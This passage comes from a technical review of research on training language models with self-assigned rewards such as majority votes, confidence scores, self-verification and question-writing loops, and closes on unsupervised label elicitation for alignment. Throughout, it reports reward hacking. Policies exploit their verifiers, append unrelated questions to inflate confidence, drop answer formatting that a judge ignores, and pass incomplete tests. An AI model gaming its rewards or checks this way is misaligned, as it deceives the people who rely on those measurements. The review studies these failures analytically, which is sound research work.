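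For comparison, they also reversed gold rewards at random. If each reward r is reversed with probability ε, the expected reward is (1 − 2ε)r + ε. Subtracting the group average removes the constant ε, so the expected update is the gold update multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With 30% of rewards reversed, the expected update has the same direction as the gold update and 40% of its size.

| Reward, on the same Qwen3-1.7B-Base answers | Answers scored wrongly | Error alignment | Corrected cosine with gold |
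|---|---|---|---|
| Gold, 20% reversed at random | 20.4% | 0.001 | 1.01 |
| Gold, 10% reversed by a shared rule | 9.7% | 0.048 | 0.77 |
| Gold, 20% reversed by a shared rule | 20.4% | 0.043 | 0.29 |
| Gold, 30% reversed by a shared rule | 31.4% | 0.042 | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.0003 | 1.00 |
| Reward model trained on preferences | Not applicable | 0.054 | 0.98 |
| Self-certainty | Not applicable | 0.049 | 0.90 |
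| Self-certainty, adjusted for length | Not applicable | 0.042 | 0.97 |
| Response length | Not applicable | 0.014 | −0.42 |

The two rows with 20.4% errors show that the pattern of the errors matters far more than their number. But error alignment alone does not determine the outcome. The reward model has the highest alignment in the table yet a cosine of 0.98, so the size of the errors and the shrinkage β must matter too. A negative cosine requires β to exceed 1, which means the shared rule reversed the gold part of the update as well as adding a perpendicular component.

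A majority vote differs from the gold reward only where the majority is wrong, and those errors are mostly specific to each problem. Self-certainty scores every answer on every prompt and gives higher scores to a confident style, even on problems where the majority is right. Because this preference is shared across problems, it remains after averaging. Its size depends on the model. After adjustment for length, the cosine was between 0.94 and 0.97 on the Qwen models but between 0.76 and 0.79 on two instruction-tuned Llama models. Without the adjustment, it fell to 0.54 on Qwen2.5-7B.

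This agrees with Rahman and colleagues' finding that self-certainty failed in every setting while votes sometimes helped. Still, a cosine of 0.9 means the direction is mostly right. An error that small at the start cannot explain accuracy falling to zero, so the error must grow during training.

### Whether the errors become coherent

Wilson and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same prompts, one with rewards based on votes and the other with gold rewards. The two copies had nearly identical accuracy on the training prompts through step 15. At step 20, the corrected cosine was still 1.00, and the vote errors were still no more aligned than random errors.

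The gold copy still ended up more accurate. On MATH500, the accuracy of a vote among 64 answers rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after 20 steps of vote training and to 84.5% after 20 steps of gold training. In a test at step 10, doubling the number of prompts per step did not clearly close the gap. Two kinds of update can therefore point in the same direction at every checkpoint and still produce different models.

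One reason could be that small errors repeat from step to step. Between steps 3 and 11, the errors at different steps had an average cosine of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the gold updates. Over T steps, the accumulated error grew roughly as T^0.594, slightly faster than the T^0.540 of a random walk with the same step sizes, while the gold signal grew as T^0.762. If these rates continued, a hundredfold increase in steps would cut the error relative to the signal by about half. The drift Wilson and colleagues measured would not cause a collapse unless the errors later became much more alike.

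The DAPO collapse is consistent with this. Once the answer 1 wins the vote on many problems, the wrong labels all push towards the same output, and a larger batch no longer averages them out. Wilson and colleagues' runs were too short to show such a change. Their 26 steps used 6,656 prompts, while accuracy in Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO run peaked after 6,400 to 9,600. The vote run did show some early signs of trouble. The gap between its vote reward and true accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.15, while the gap in the gold run stayed near 0.09, and the vote run's entropy rose sharply after step 15. Measuring error alignment from the peak to the collapse would show whether coherence is the cause.

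The match also weakened temporarily within the run. The cosine between the vote and gold updates on the same batch was 0.93 at the start, 0.81 at step 10 and 0.97 at step 20. The gold updates also agreed unusually poorly with each other at step 10, and a second run with a different seed had the same dip. Wilson and colleagues have no explanation for it.

They did find an advantage in recomputing the votes as the policy changes. At step 20, labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as current votes (correct on 33% of prompts, against 35%), but delivered only 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% for current votes. Shafayat and colleagues succeeded with stored votes, but the two findings are compatible if stored labels slow progress and don't drift with the policy. In that case, a developer has to trade speed against stability.

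### Gains from rewards unrelated to correctness

Early gains on Qwen models may have a cause other than the accuracy of votes. Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that these models improve even when trained on rewards unrelated to correctness. Wilson and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own training results, which all come from one Qwen model.

The gradient measurements make the effect harder to explain, because a random reward has no preferred direction on average and its measured cosine with gold stays near zero at every batch size. Any systematic gain must come from another part of the training procedure. *Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues that traces a fall in entropy under spurious rewards to the cap on changes in token probability. Wilson and colleagues compare updates at a point where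 this cap is inactive, so their method would not detect an effect caused by it.

Formatting may also inflate the agreement between votes and gold rewards. Both give zero to an answer the software cannot read, and at the first step of training about a third of Qwen3-4B-Base's answers were unreadable. Both rewards would therefore train the model to put its answer in a box on every prompt, which would add a common direction to the two updates. Formatting is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the instruction-tuned Llama models, which presumably made fewer such errors, also had corrected cosines near 1. Repeating the comparison on readable answers alone would show how much formatting contributes.

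Results on unseen problems suggest that training on majority votes changed more than answer formatting. Before training, 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH500 had a wrong majority among 64 answers. After 20 training steps, 13 of those 66 (20%) had a correct majority, while resampling alone would produce 7%. Only 3 of the other 68 went from a correct majority to a wrong one. These votes exclude unreadable answers, so better formatting should affect them less than it affects the accuracy of single answers, which rose from 18.5% to 37.4%. But the experiment did not include a run on random rewards, so it cannot show that the votes caused the improvement.

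### A slower teacher and rephrased questions

Several groups have tried to prevent collapse without adding an external reward. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of making the labels less dependent on the policy's latest answers. In version I, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rewrites each question with a different story but the same answer, and the majority answer to each wording becomes the label for the other. In version II, a second copy of the model supplies the votes. Its weights are a moving average of the policy's weights, so it changes slowly, and the schedule makes it almost fixed by the end of the run.

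The training runs lasted 170 to 220 steps on MATH and 300 to 330 steps on the 14,109 English-language problems in DAPO. Version I stayed stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO. Rephrasing questions does not remove the shortcut, because a policy that gives every question the same answer also gives that answer to the rephrased ones.

Version II stayed stable on both sets. Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on DAPO with version II, reached 77.8% on MATH500, compared with 73.4% with ordinary votes and 83.6% with gold rewards. Version II's labels became more accurate during training, while the labels from ordinary votes improved briefly and then became almost all wrong. Labels from a copy with frozen weights stayed nearly constant in accuracy and led to somewhat worse final results, which fits the trade-off between speed and stability. A combined version III often did slightly better than version II.

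Training with Version II went through DAPO about three times, or roughly 40,000 problems, without collapsing. That is clearly better than ordinary votes did under the same settings, but He and colleagues' best-tuned run with a smaller model lasted about 68,000 problems before it failed. Longer runs are needed to show whether Version II prevents collapse or only delays it. The researchers monitored training with 5,000 labelled MATH problems, including the 500 in the final test, so labels could have guided their decisions even though they did not enter the reward.

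The repairs add little on small sets, where collapse is less of a danger. When Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base directly on 83 AMC problems, ordinary votes raised accuracy from 20.9% to 50.9%, while version I reached 52.9% and version II reached 48.6%.

### Two rewards and a penalty on a few tokens

Joarder and colleagues combine agreement and confidence rewards, expecting each to block the other's shortcut. The agreement reward is the share of sampled answers that match a given answer, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The confidence reward is self-certainty. They scale each reward separately within the group of sampled answers so that self-certainty doesn't dominate the update, then average the two.

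They trained on MATH with 126 questions per step and tested the models every 20 steps. Qwen2.5-1.5B failed in opposite ways when trained on each reward separately. With agreement alone, accuracy on the GSM8K word problems fell from 71.8% to zero between steps 120 and 140, and the answers became longer and less predictable. This rise in entropy resembles the late stage of Wilson and colleagues' vote run. With self-certainty alone, answers shrank from about 990 tokens to about 100.

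Combining the two self-assigned rewards kept GSM8K accuracy between 65% and 73% through step 200, but accuracy then fell to 56.6% at step 240 and 1.1% at step 260. The combination therefore delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, as one would expect when a single policy determines both rewards.

Joarder and colleagues then added a penalty called KL-Cov. For each token, they multiply how far its log-probability is above the batch average by how far its answer's advantage is above average. The product is high for tokens that are already probable and belong to well-rewarded answers. Reinforcing these tokens reduces entropy fastest, so KL-Cov penalizes changes in probability for the 2% of tokens with the highest products.

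With this penalty, Qwen2.5-1.5B kept 88.9% of its peak GSM8K accuracy at step 340, after nearly six passes through MATH. The copy trained with gold rewards kept 97.7%. The 3-billion-weight model kept 95.2%. A 7-billion-weight model had lost no accuracy by step 240, whereas with self-certainty alone its accuracy had fallen to zero by step 100. The penalty prevented sudden failure in these runs, although the smallest model still declined. Each result comes from a single run, and Joarder and colleagues claim resistance to collapse rather than immunity.

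The main comparison uses the step 160 checkpoint for every method, rather than using labels to pick a separate one for each. Joarder and colleagues describe this step as before the late collapse of the single-reward runs. But self-certainty had peaked at steps 40 to 60, so its results look worse at step 160 than they would have at the peak. The accuracy retained at the end of training is better evidence for the repair.

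### Selecting among confident answers

*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps self-certainty as the only signal but changes how it is converted into a reward. Averaging self-certainty over a whole answer can hide uncertain passages behind very confident ones. The method, SIF, instead ranks the tokens of each answer by self-certainty and compares answers at several points in this ranking, from the most certain tokens to the least. An answer gets a reward of 1 only if it beats at least three quarters of the others, and it must win at enough of these points to beat another answer. SIF ignores very short answers and skips groups in which all rewards are equal.

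The motivation came from an experiment that rewarded only the tokens at one end of the certainty ranking. Training on the most certain tenth brought quick gains and then a steep decline, while training on the least certain tenth kept more of its early improvement.

After training on MATH, Lu and colleagues tested three models on 12 sets of mathematics and science questions. They used labelled validation problems to choose the best checkpoint for Intuitor but also reported SIF's final checkpoint, which needs no such choice:

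| Model | Before training | Intuitor, best checkpoint | SIF, final checkpoint | SIF, best checkpoint | Gold rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 26.2% | 26.9% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 39.2% | 39.1% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 45.3% | 46.6% | 43.8% |

The comparison favours Intuitor, so SIF's lead is good evidence that SIF retains more of its gains. The small differences between SIF's best and final checkpoints also indicate that these runs did not collapse. However, Qwen3-1.7B had passed its peak by the end of training. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 88.1% before training to 83.6% at the end, while training with gold rewards left it at 88.2%.

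On both Qwen models, SIF also beat training on correct answers (gold rewards). A reward with no information about correctness should not normally do that, so part of the gain may come from longer answers or from gold-reward runs that performed worse than they could have. The Llama result, where SIF finished behind gold rewards, gives a more conservative estimate of SIF's benefit.

In separate test-time runs of 80 steps, Lu and colleagues used no labels to train or to choose a checkpoint, and the improvements lasted to the end. But SIF still favours confident answers on every prompt, so by Wilson and colleagues' criterion its errors should share a direction that larger batches cannot remove. These runs test that prediction only weakly, because even ordinary majority votes remain stable over 80 steps on a small set of questions.

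## Experiments that add an outside check

With all of these repairs, the policy still evaluates its own outputs. In other experiments, researchers keep the training algorithm, usually GRPO, but base the evaluation on a program, a document or a second model. In one prominent case, the supposedly external check is the policy itself.

### Arithmetic puzzles that the model marks itself

In a Countdown puzzle, the player combines a few numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. For example, 3, 7 and 25 can make 46 as 25 + 7 × 3. There are 192 ways to order three numbers, choose the operations and place the brackets, and 7,680 ways for four numbers, though some of the resulting expressions are equivalent. Checking a proposed expression takes only two or three calculations.

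He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 of these puzzles and tested them on another 1,000. They compared a gold reward, mean log-likelihood, and self-verification, in which the model reads a proposed expression and answers true or false. Both models became more accurate with self-verification than with mean log-likelihood.

Around step 200, the verdicts began to agree less often with the gold reward, but agreement then recovered and settled above 50%. He and colleagues interpret the dip as the policy exploiting the verifier, and the recovery as a sign that the policy was learning to solve the puzzles. The better evidence of learning is that true accuracy kept rising, even during the dip. Agreement above 50% is weaker evidence because a verifier that approved everything would agree with the gold reward whenever the policy was right. If the policy solved 60% of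 the puzzles, that verifier would reach 60% agreement.

He and colleagues count this reward as external, but it is intrinsic because the model does the arithmetic itself. The prompts in their appendix give the verifier only the expression, the permitted numbers and the target, with instructions to confirm that the expression uses each number exactly once and equals the target. They include no calculator output or reference answer. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, reserve "verifier" for evaluators with guarantees of soundness and call the rest judges, so the Countdown model is a judge in their terms.

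The prompt includes some human knowledge, because people wrote the rules for exactly what counts as a solution. Unlike a vote or a confidence score, self-verification uses those rules directly by asking whether a proposed solution meets them. That question has a definite answer, which even a small model can often work out.

Success depends on the model and the wording of the prompt. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of two prompts, the longer one, which includes instructions for the verifier not to look for its own solution and to reject anything that is not an arithmetic expression. The instruction-tuned version learned with both, and its accuracy rose from above 60% to above 80%. A program that evaluates expressions would not be affected by a prompt's wording.

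The Countdown result is therefore evidence that an intrinsic reward can work when the model can check answers reliably. It may not extend to other puzzles, since Song and colleagues found that most models could not usefully check their own small sudoku grids. Chen and colleagues describe a similar limit in research on self-correction, where models without outside help can still fix some violations of explicit, checkable constraints but do worse with open-ended reasoning.

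### A second model as the judge

In *PRISM*, Ghimire, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested a judge separate from the policy. They first reproduced the known failure of confidence-based rewards by training Qwen2.5-3B on MATH with Intuitor's settings for 300 steps, about six passes through the data. Under each of the three rewards they tried, accuracy rose during the first pass and later fell, soonest with token-level entropy and latest with self-certainty. The policy trained on self-certainty learned to add new, unrelated questions to the end of its answers.

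Average reward and average accuracy, measured over a moving window of steps, had almost no correlation for any of the three rewards. Confidence might still help to rank individual answers, even if its average is a poor guide to training progress.

A second test measured how often self-certainty ranks right answers above wrong ones. Across pairs of one right and one wrong answer to MATH500 problems from the untrained model, self-certainty was higher for the right answer only 44% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The paper calls this figure an effect size; it equals the reported test statistic divided by the number of pairs. However, these pairs mix answers to different problems, whereas GRPO compares answers to the same problem, so self-certainty could work better in training than in this test.

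The separate judge, GenPRM-7B, ranked the right answer higher in 89% of pairs. It is a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution as well as the result. For each paragraph, it writes out its reasoning, optionally checks it with code, and then answers yes or no. Ghimire and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the probability of "yes" for the weakest paragraph and the probability of "yes" for the whole solution. If the weakest paragraph scores 0.2 and the whole solution scores 0.9, the combined score is 2 × 0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 0.33, so one bad step greatly lowers the combined score.

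The policy still failed in one respect when trained on this reward alone. Its accuracy rose and then dropped suddenly, while GenPRM's scores kept rising. The policy had stopped putting its final answers in a box, which GenPRM did not penalize, but the grading software gave unboxed answers zero. Some of those answers may well have been right.

PRISM adds self-certainty back to fix this. It computes a separate GRPO advantage for each reward, weights the self-certainty advantage by γ, and adds the two. The self-certainty reward quickly trains the policy to use the expected format, and the GenPRM reward limits overconfidence. The table gives accuracy after six passes through the training set, rather than at the best checkpoint.

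| Reward | 3B: GSM8K | 3B: MATH500 | 3B: Minerva | 7B: GSM8K | 7B: MATH500 | 7B: Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.6% | 57.8% | 9.6% | 57.1% | 61.4% | 12.1% |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 1.1% | 12.4% | 0.4% | 46.6% | 69.8% | 36.8% |
| GenPRM | 74.6% | 62.0% | 0.4% | 51.4% | 58.0% | 20.2% |
| Both (PRISM) | 82.3% | 63.6% | 29.4% | 84.3% | 73.2% | 37.9% |
| Gold | 84.6% | 67.2% | 25.7% | 67.9% | 72.0% | 34.2% |

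The smaller model was trained on MATH and the larger one on the harder DAPO problems. Ghimire and colleagues say that PRISM beats Intuitor by about 34% on average. That figure is in percentage points and is the average of a 54-point lead on the smaller model, where Intuitor had collapsed, and a 14-point lead on the larger one, where it had not. PRISM also beats gold rewards by 16 points on GSM8K with the larger model. GenPRM's judgments are unlikely to be more accurate than the answer key, so much of that lead probably reflects formatting or the settings of the gold run.

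The comparison shows that a judge with different weights can supply information that the policy's confidence lacks. But GenPRM is a fixed proxy, with the weaknesses of any fixed reward model. Ghimire and colleagues acknowledge that the policy can improve only as far as the judge can recognise good reasoning, and that errors the judge misses can become entrenched. In their runs the judge was at least as large as the policy, but a developer training the strongest model available would have no stronger judge to use.

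### A hundred worked examples

Outside information can also enter as examples to imitate. Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data Approximates More*, combined self-certainty training on 3,000 unlabelled cybersecurity questions with 100 verified reasoning traces (worked solutions that end in a known answer). These traces were about 3% of the available supervised set.

The HyTuning method sets how much weight self-certainty gets on each question that has a trace. After each step of the policy's reasoning, it measures the probability the policy assigns to its eventual answer. It then averages the changes in log-probability, counting decreases as zero. If the probability goes from 0.10 to 0.30, then 0.20, then 0.80, the gains are ln 3, 0 and ln 4, which average 0.83. A low average shifts the update towards imitating the verified trace.

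This score is itself intrinsic. When four human experts rated the reasoning, they found that poorly supported reasoning was concentrated among the low scores, but a high score did not reliably indicate good reasoning. Most of the unlabelled questions have no trace to use, so the policy trains on plain self-certainty. The verified examples can affect its answers to those questions only through the shared weights.

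Before training, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 39.8% on three cybersecurity tests and one general-knowledge test. Imitating the 100 traces alone raised the average to 47.8%, self-certainty training alone on the unlabelled questions raised it to 49.4%, and HyTuning, which combines the two, raised it to 54.1%. In a similar experiment on two finance tests, the traces alone added 3 percentage points, self-certainty alone added 20, and the combination added 28.

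How Ma and colleagues combined imitation with self-certainty mattered as much as having the examples. Giving the two equal weight throughout led to lower average accuracy than removing the imitation of traces altogether.

The examples also made high confidence more informative. When Ma and colleagues looked at only the most confident 5% of each system's answers instead of the most confident 20%, Intuitor's errors were more serious by one measure, while HyTuning's were less serious. However, 4 of HyTuning's 25 most confident answers on one test were wrong.

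The experiment does not show whether the examples prevent collapse. Intuitor's accuracy on the 3,000 unlabelled questions rose steadily and then levelled off, so there was no collapse for the examples to prevent. A model about ten times the policy's size also wrote these questions, rather than the policy itself.

### When the model also writes the questions

A loop comes closer to being closed when the model sets its own tasks. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, describe several such methods in a common form. Two copies of one pretrained model take different roles. The Challenger writes questions and the Solver answers them, and both train by reinforcement learning. Let p be the share of the Solver's attempts that count as successful:

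| Method | What earns the Challenger a high reward | What decides whether the Solver is right |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | 1 − p, or nothing if p = 0 | The result of running Python code |
| R-Zero | p close to ½, with a penalty for repeated questions | The Solver's majority answer |
| SPICE | Answers that vary as much as they would at p = ½ | An answer taken from a source document |

Suppose the Challenger writes a short program and asks for its output, and nine of the Solver's ten answers give the same wrong output. Absolute Zero would run the program and mark all nine wrong, while R-Zero would mark them right.

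R-Zero's Challenger makes this problem worse. Without an answer key, p can only measure agreement with the vote, so the Challenger gets the highest reward for questions on which about half the Solver's answers match the majority. The majority answer to such questions is unlikely to be reliable. The vote may also split because a question is ambiguous rather than difficult. Absolute Zero also rewards its Challenger for questions that the Solver usually gets wrong, but there the program's output is correct even when few of the Solver's answers match it.

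One would therefore expect Absolute Zero to do better. Yu and colleagues give the following averages over five mathematics tests and four tests of general reasoning:

| Method | Human material used in training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | None, but with a Python interpreter | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | About 2,300 examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
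| R-Few, 5% | About 11,600 examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | A large collection of documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner | About 232,000 examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

R-Zero is slightly ahead of Absolute Zero on both models. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their different checks, because Absolute Zero trains only on programming tasks and none of the nine tests is a programming test. Yu and colleagues also ran R-Zero themselves but took the Absolute Zero and SPICE results from the SPICE paper. Still, the table is a reason not to rank methods only by how sound their checks are. Over a limited run, a perfect check on a narrow set of tasks may help less than a fallible check on tasks closer to the test.

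Longer runs should favour a sound outside check, but such a check does not remove every obstacle. Yu and colleagues report that both R-Zero and Absolute Zero often stop improving early and can then get worse, and they give two reasons. The first is "concept drift", in which the model reinforces its own mistakes. A Python interpreter can prevent this for questions about code. The second is "diversity collapse", in which the Challenger keeps returning to familiar kinds of question, and answering those correctly does not make the questions more varied.

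Yu and colleagues' own method, R-Few, addresses both problems with human examples from WebInstruct, a set of questions and answers collected from the web. The Challenger is given between zero and five of these examples before it writes a question. The Solver trains on human and generated questions of middling difficulty, with extra weight on the human ones. R-Few improves for longer than R-Zero before levelling off, and with 5% of WebInstruct its average is 2.5 points higher on the smaller model and 3.0 on the larger. The examples may not account for all of that gain. When Yu and colleagues tested the parts of R-Few separately, its curriculum, which ranks human and generated questions by difficulty as training proceeds, also contributed.

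The number of useful rounds varies widely among related methods. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains models to answer questions by searching, Solvers with 3 and 7 billion weights peaked within about 50 steps of the first phase, and results after the second round depended on model size. *MM-Zero* (2026) uses no outside data to train models that answer questions about images. Its 8-billion-weight Solver improved from 50.7% to 54.1% on visual mathematics in three rounds, and its average accuracy was still rising after five. Five rounds without a decline are evidence that such loops don't have to fail early, but they could still fail later, since the majority-vote runs on DAPO also improved for hundreds of steps before they collapsed.

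New questions can help even when nobody supplies the answers. *RemoteZero* (2026), a method for locating things in satellite images, improved over six rounds on a fixed set of questions but had nearly levelled off by the sixth. When the researchers instead doubled the total number of questions for each new version, accuracy kept rising. They conclude that the limited supply of questions caused the plateau. If so, better verdicts will not solve this problem for a loop that writes its own questions, because its Challenger has to produce varied questions from the weights it started with.

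### What a compiler or proof checker guarantees

He and colleagues argue that "a compiler does not become a weaker verifier as the model improves". Training the policy doesn't change the rules that a compiler or proof checker applies. A proof with an invalid step therefore fails throughout training, even if the policy becomes confident in that step or repeats it often.

The guarantee covers the rules people gave the checker, which may differ from what they wanted. Suppose a programmer asks for the largest number in a list and tests the program on two lists, [1, 2, 3] and [4, 9]. A program that returns the last number passes both tests. The interpreter ran both tests correctly, but the tests were incomplete.

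Such gaps do more damage on harder problems, where fewer of the policy's programs are correct, even if the tests stay equally good. Suppose the tests accept all correct programs and reject 99% of wrong ones. If half of the policy's programs are correct, only about 1% of those that pass are wrong. If one in a thousand is correct, about 91% of those that pass are wrong. The rewards can therefore become less accurate as the policy moves on to harder tasks, and training then makes the accepted mistakes more common.

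Proof checkers avoid most of this problem, since they examine every step instead of a sample of cases. Their weak point is the translation of a problem into formal language. If the translator accidentally includes contradictory assumptions, such as x < 0 and x > 1, any conclusion follows from them, and the checker is correct to accept its proof. He and colleagues note that AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system, trained on millions of problems that software had translated automatically. A wrong translation doesn't necessarily harm this training, because a valid proof of an unintended statement is still practice. Wrong translations matter more when someone relies on the result, or when the policy itself writes the translations and gets more reward for easy ones.

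A developer who finds the faulty list program can add a test where the largest number comes first in the list, which will catch that mistake from then on. But somebody has to notice the mistake first, and for many goals nobody knows how to write a test.

In *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) counted 55 working improvement loops across 22 fields. They sorted the fields by the best available check on practical work: executable tests or exact answers, simulation, reproduction of a published result, a physical procedure with instruments, and expert judgement against a rubric. All but two of the loops were in fields with one of the first three kinds of check. The exceptions were a loop in robotic manipulation and one in law for the narrow task of classifying criminal charges.

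Eight fields had no loops. When Tan and colleagues extended the count from 22 loops to 55 in August 2026, none of the additions was in a field that relied on instruments or expert judgement. Differences in model ability do not seem to explain the gap. Models scored between 67.8 and 80.8 on knowledge tests in economics, clinical decision support, law, history and philosophy, about as well as in some fields where loops exist. Across the 17 fields with comparable scores, the type of check was still clearly associated with the number of loops after adjusting for ability, but the association with ability was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the type of check.

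The count reflects what researchers chose to build, and they may have chosen programming and mathematics because these are convenient. It doesn't show that a loop in history or philosophy would fail, but it does mean there is almost no direct evidence of such loops succeeding. Chen and colleagues raise another difficulty. Before anything can be checked, someone has to choose which questions are worth answering, and a checker that works perfectly on a given question does not help with that choice.

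### How much outside information is enough

If small amounts of outside information were enough to stabilise a loop, the cost of labels would matter much less. Ma and colleagues' results give three points on a curve:

| Verified traces | ASBench | CSEBenchmark | CyberMetric | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Intuitor) | 47.6% | 32.1% | 70.0% | 47.6% | 49.4% |
| 100 | 48.9% | 39.1% | 73.2% | 55.2% | 54.1% |
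| Full set, about 30 times as many | 52.6% | 43.7% | 76.6% | 54.0% | 56.7% |

The first 100 traces added 4.7 points, and the rest added another 2.6. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, 100 traces did better than the full set. Ma and colleagues suggest that about 100 are enough to steady the self-certainty training and that further traces mainly teach cybersecurity. A set of 100 traces chosen for quality matched 1,000 on two of the three cybersecurity tests, although choosing them required criteria from experts and a much stronger model to apply those criteria.

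Returns diminish less clearly in Yu and colleagues' experiment. The 4-billion-weight model gained 1.7 points over R-Zero with the first 2,300 examples and another 0.8 with the next 9,300. The 8-billion-weight model gained 1.4 points and then another 1.6. The useful number of examples may grow with model size, but two models and three quantities of examples are too few to tell.

*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) uses its labels on easy problems and has the model label harder ones over three rounds. The model's labels became more accurate with each round, even though the selected problems became harder. The opposite happens in a majority-vote collapse. This result suggests that the order in which a model is trained on problems affects how much it improves from a given number of labels.

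These amounts are not directly comparable. Ma and colleagues' 3% is a share of the available traces, and Yu and colleagues' 1% is a share of WebInstruct, so neither is the proportion of training updates that depend on outside information. Rahman and colleagues' work with corrupted labels does give that proportion, and 30% correct labels were enough for Qwen models on mathematics and science. However, those labels stayed fixed as the policy changed.

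All these experiments also use a fixed stock of outside information, but a loop that runs indefinitely needs a continuing supply. In R-Few, for example, the Solver trains only on questions of middling difficulty, so it stops training on human examples once it has mastered them. The Challenger still sees those examples, but unless people add harder ones, the Solver's answers get less outside correction as it improves. In Zenil and colleagues' idealised calculation, the share of real data can fall towards zero and still correct a model's errors, as long as it falls slowly enough. But that calculation is about imitation and does not include a reward that the policy can exploit.

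The minimum amount of grounding is therefore unknown. To measure it, researchers would have to start with a run that collapses without outside information, repeat it with increasing amounts, and continue each run well past the point where the original collapsed. Ma and colleagues come closest to varying the amount under one method, but their run without traces did not collapse, and they tried no amount between zero and 100.

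## Whether self-generated signals can improve alignment

The experiments so far tested ability, measured by whether a model's answers are right. Alignment means that a model does what people intend and continues to do so as it changes. A model can get better at mathematics without becoming better aligned, so results about ability are weak evidence about alignment.

Researchers discovered reward collapse in mathematics by checking answers against a key. There is rarely a key for how frankly to criticise someone's business plan, or for whether to help with a request that might be harmful. People also disagree about such questions, so even human labels are a rough standard. A model's judgement could therefore get worse for a long time without anyone noticing, while its self-assigned reward kept rising. Majority votes are also hard to use, because two good pieces of advice rarely match word for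 word. Alignment methods usually ask the model to judge responses instead, for example by choosing the better of two.

### Labels that fit together

The best case for internal signals comes from a team based mainly at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, assume that pretraining has already taught a model concepts such as truthfulness and helpfulness. A developer then only needs to find the labels that express them. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), takes a set of statements such as "response A is more helpful and harmless than response B" and searches for the true-or-false labels that fit together best. It scores a labelled set D by

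U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D)

Here xᵢ is a statement, yᵢ is its label, and P is the probability the pretrained model assigns to that label. The sum, called mutual predictability, is high when the model can predict each label from the others. I(D) counts contradictions, such as labels that rank A above B and also B above A, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

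Two thousand statements have about 10⁶⁰² possible labellings, so ICM cannot try them all. It starts with about eight examples labelled at random. It then picks another example, gives it the label the model finds most likely, and changes labels to remove any contradictions. ICM keeps changes that raise the score and sometimes keeps changes that lower it, though less often when the drop is large or the search is nearly over. It can return to examples it has already labelled, which lets it correct early mistakes.

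Wen and colleagues give a small example with four statements. One says that lying is more harmless than honesty, and another says the reverse. The other two compare hacking unit tests with writing correct code, in both directions. Ruling out contradictions leaves four of the 16 possible labellings. One of these approves of honesty and correct code, and another approves of lying and hacked tests. Each follows a single rule. The search for a labelling favours the first because of the meaning of "harmless" that the model learned in pretraining. It would favour the second if the model had learned the opposite meaning.

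On three standard tasks, Llama models fine-tuned on ICM's labels did about as well as models fine-tuned on labels from an answer key or from people:

| Task | Answer key or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to GSM8K word problems | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |

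The Alpaca result matters most for alignment. Each training label came from one person, while the test labels came from a vote among four people. ICM therefore predicted the majority human opinion slightly better than single annotators' labels did, probably because it averages out individual quirks. Since the test measured agreement with human opinion, it could not show that ICM had found a better standard.

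Wen and colleagues also trained a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They used a version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on the labels, and ran reinforcement learning against it for 250,000 episodes. A second reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, scored the result the same on average as an assistant trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on mathematics and code. If both reward models favor responses that people would not endorse, the comparison would count those responses as improvements. Training the first reward model before reinforcement learning began also avoided one known cause of collapse, because its labels did not change with the policy.

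ICM fails when the model has no reason to think of the intended concept. Wen and colleagues tested it on pairs of poems, defining the better poem in each pair as the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing. In a blog post on the method, Anthropic lists this as one of two important limitations. The other is that ICM does not work with long inputs.

### Simpler methods and harder tests

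Later work suggests that much of ICM's success comes from making the task clear to the model. In *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues gave pretrained models a few examples with random labels. These examples showed only what the task looked like, yet they closed 53% to 93% of the accuracy gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correct examples. Reusing the model's own predictions as examples, while removing contradictions, closed 83% to 100% of the gap.

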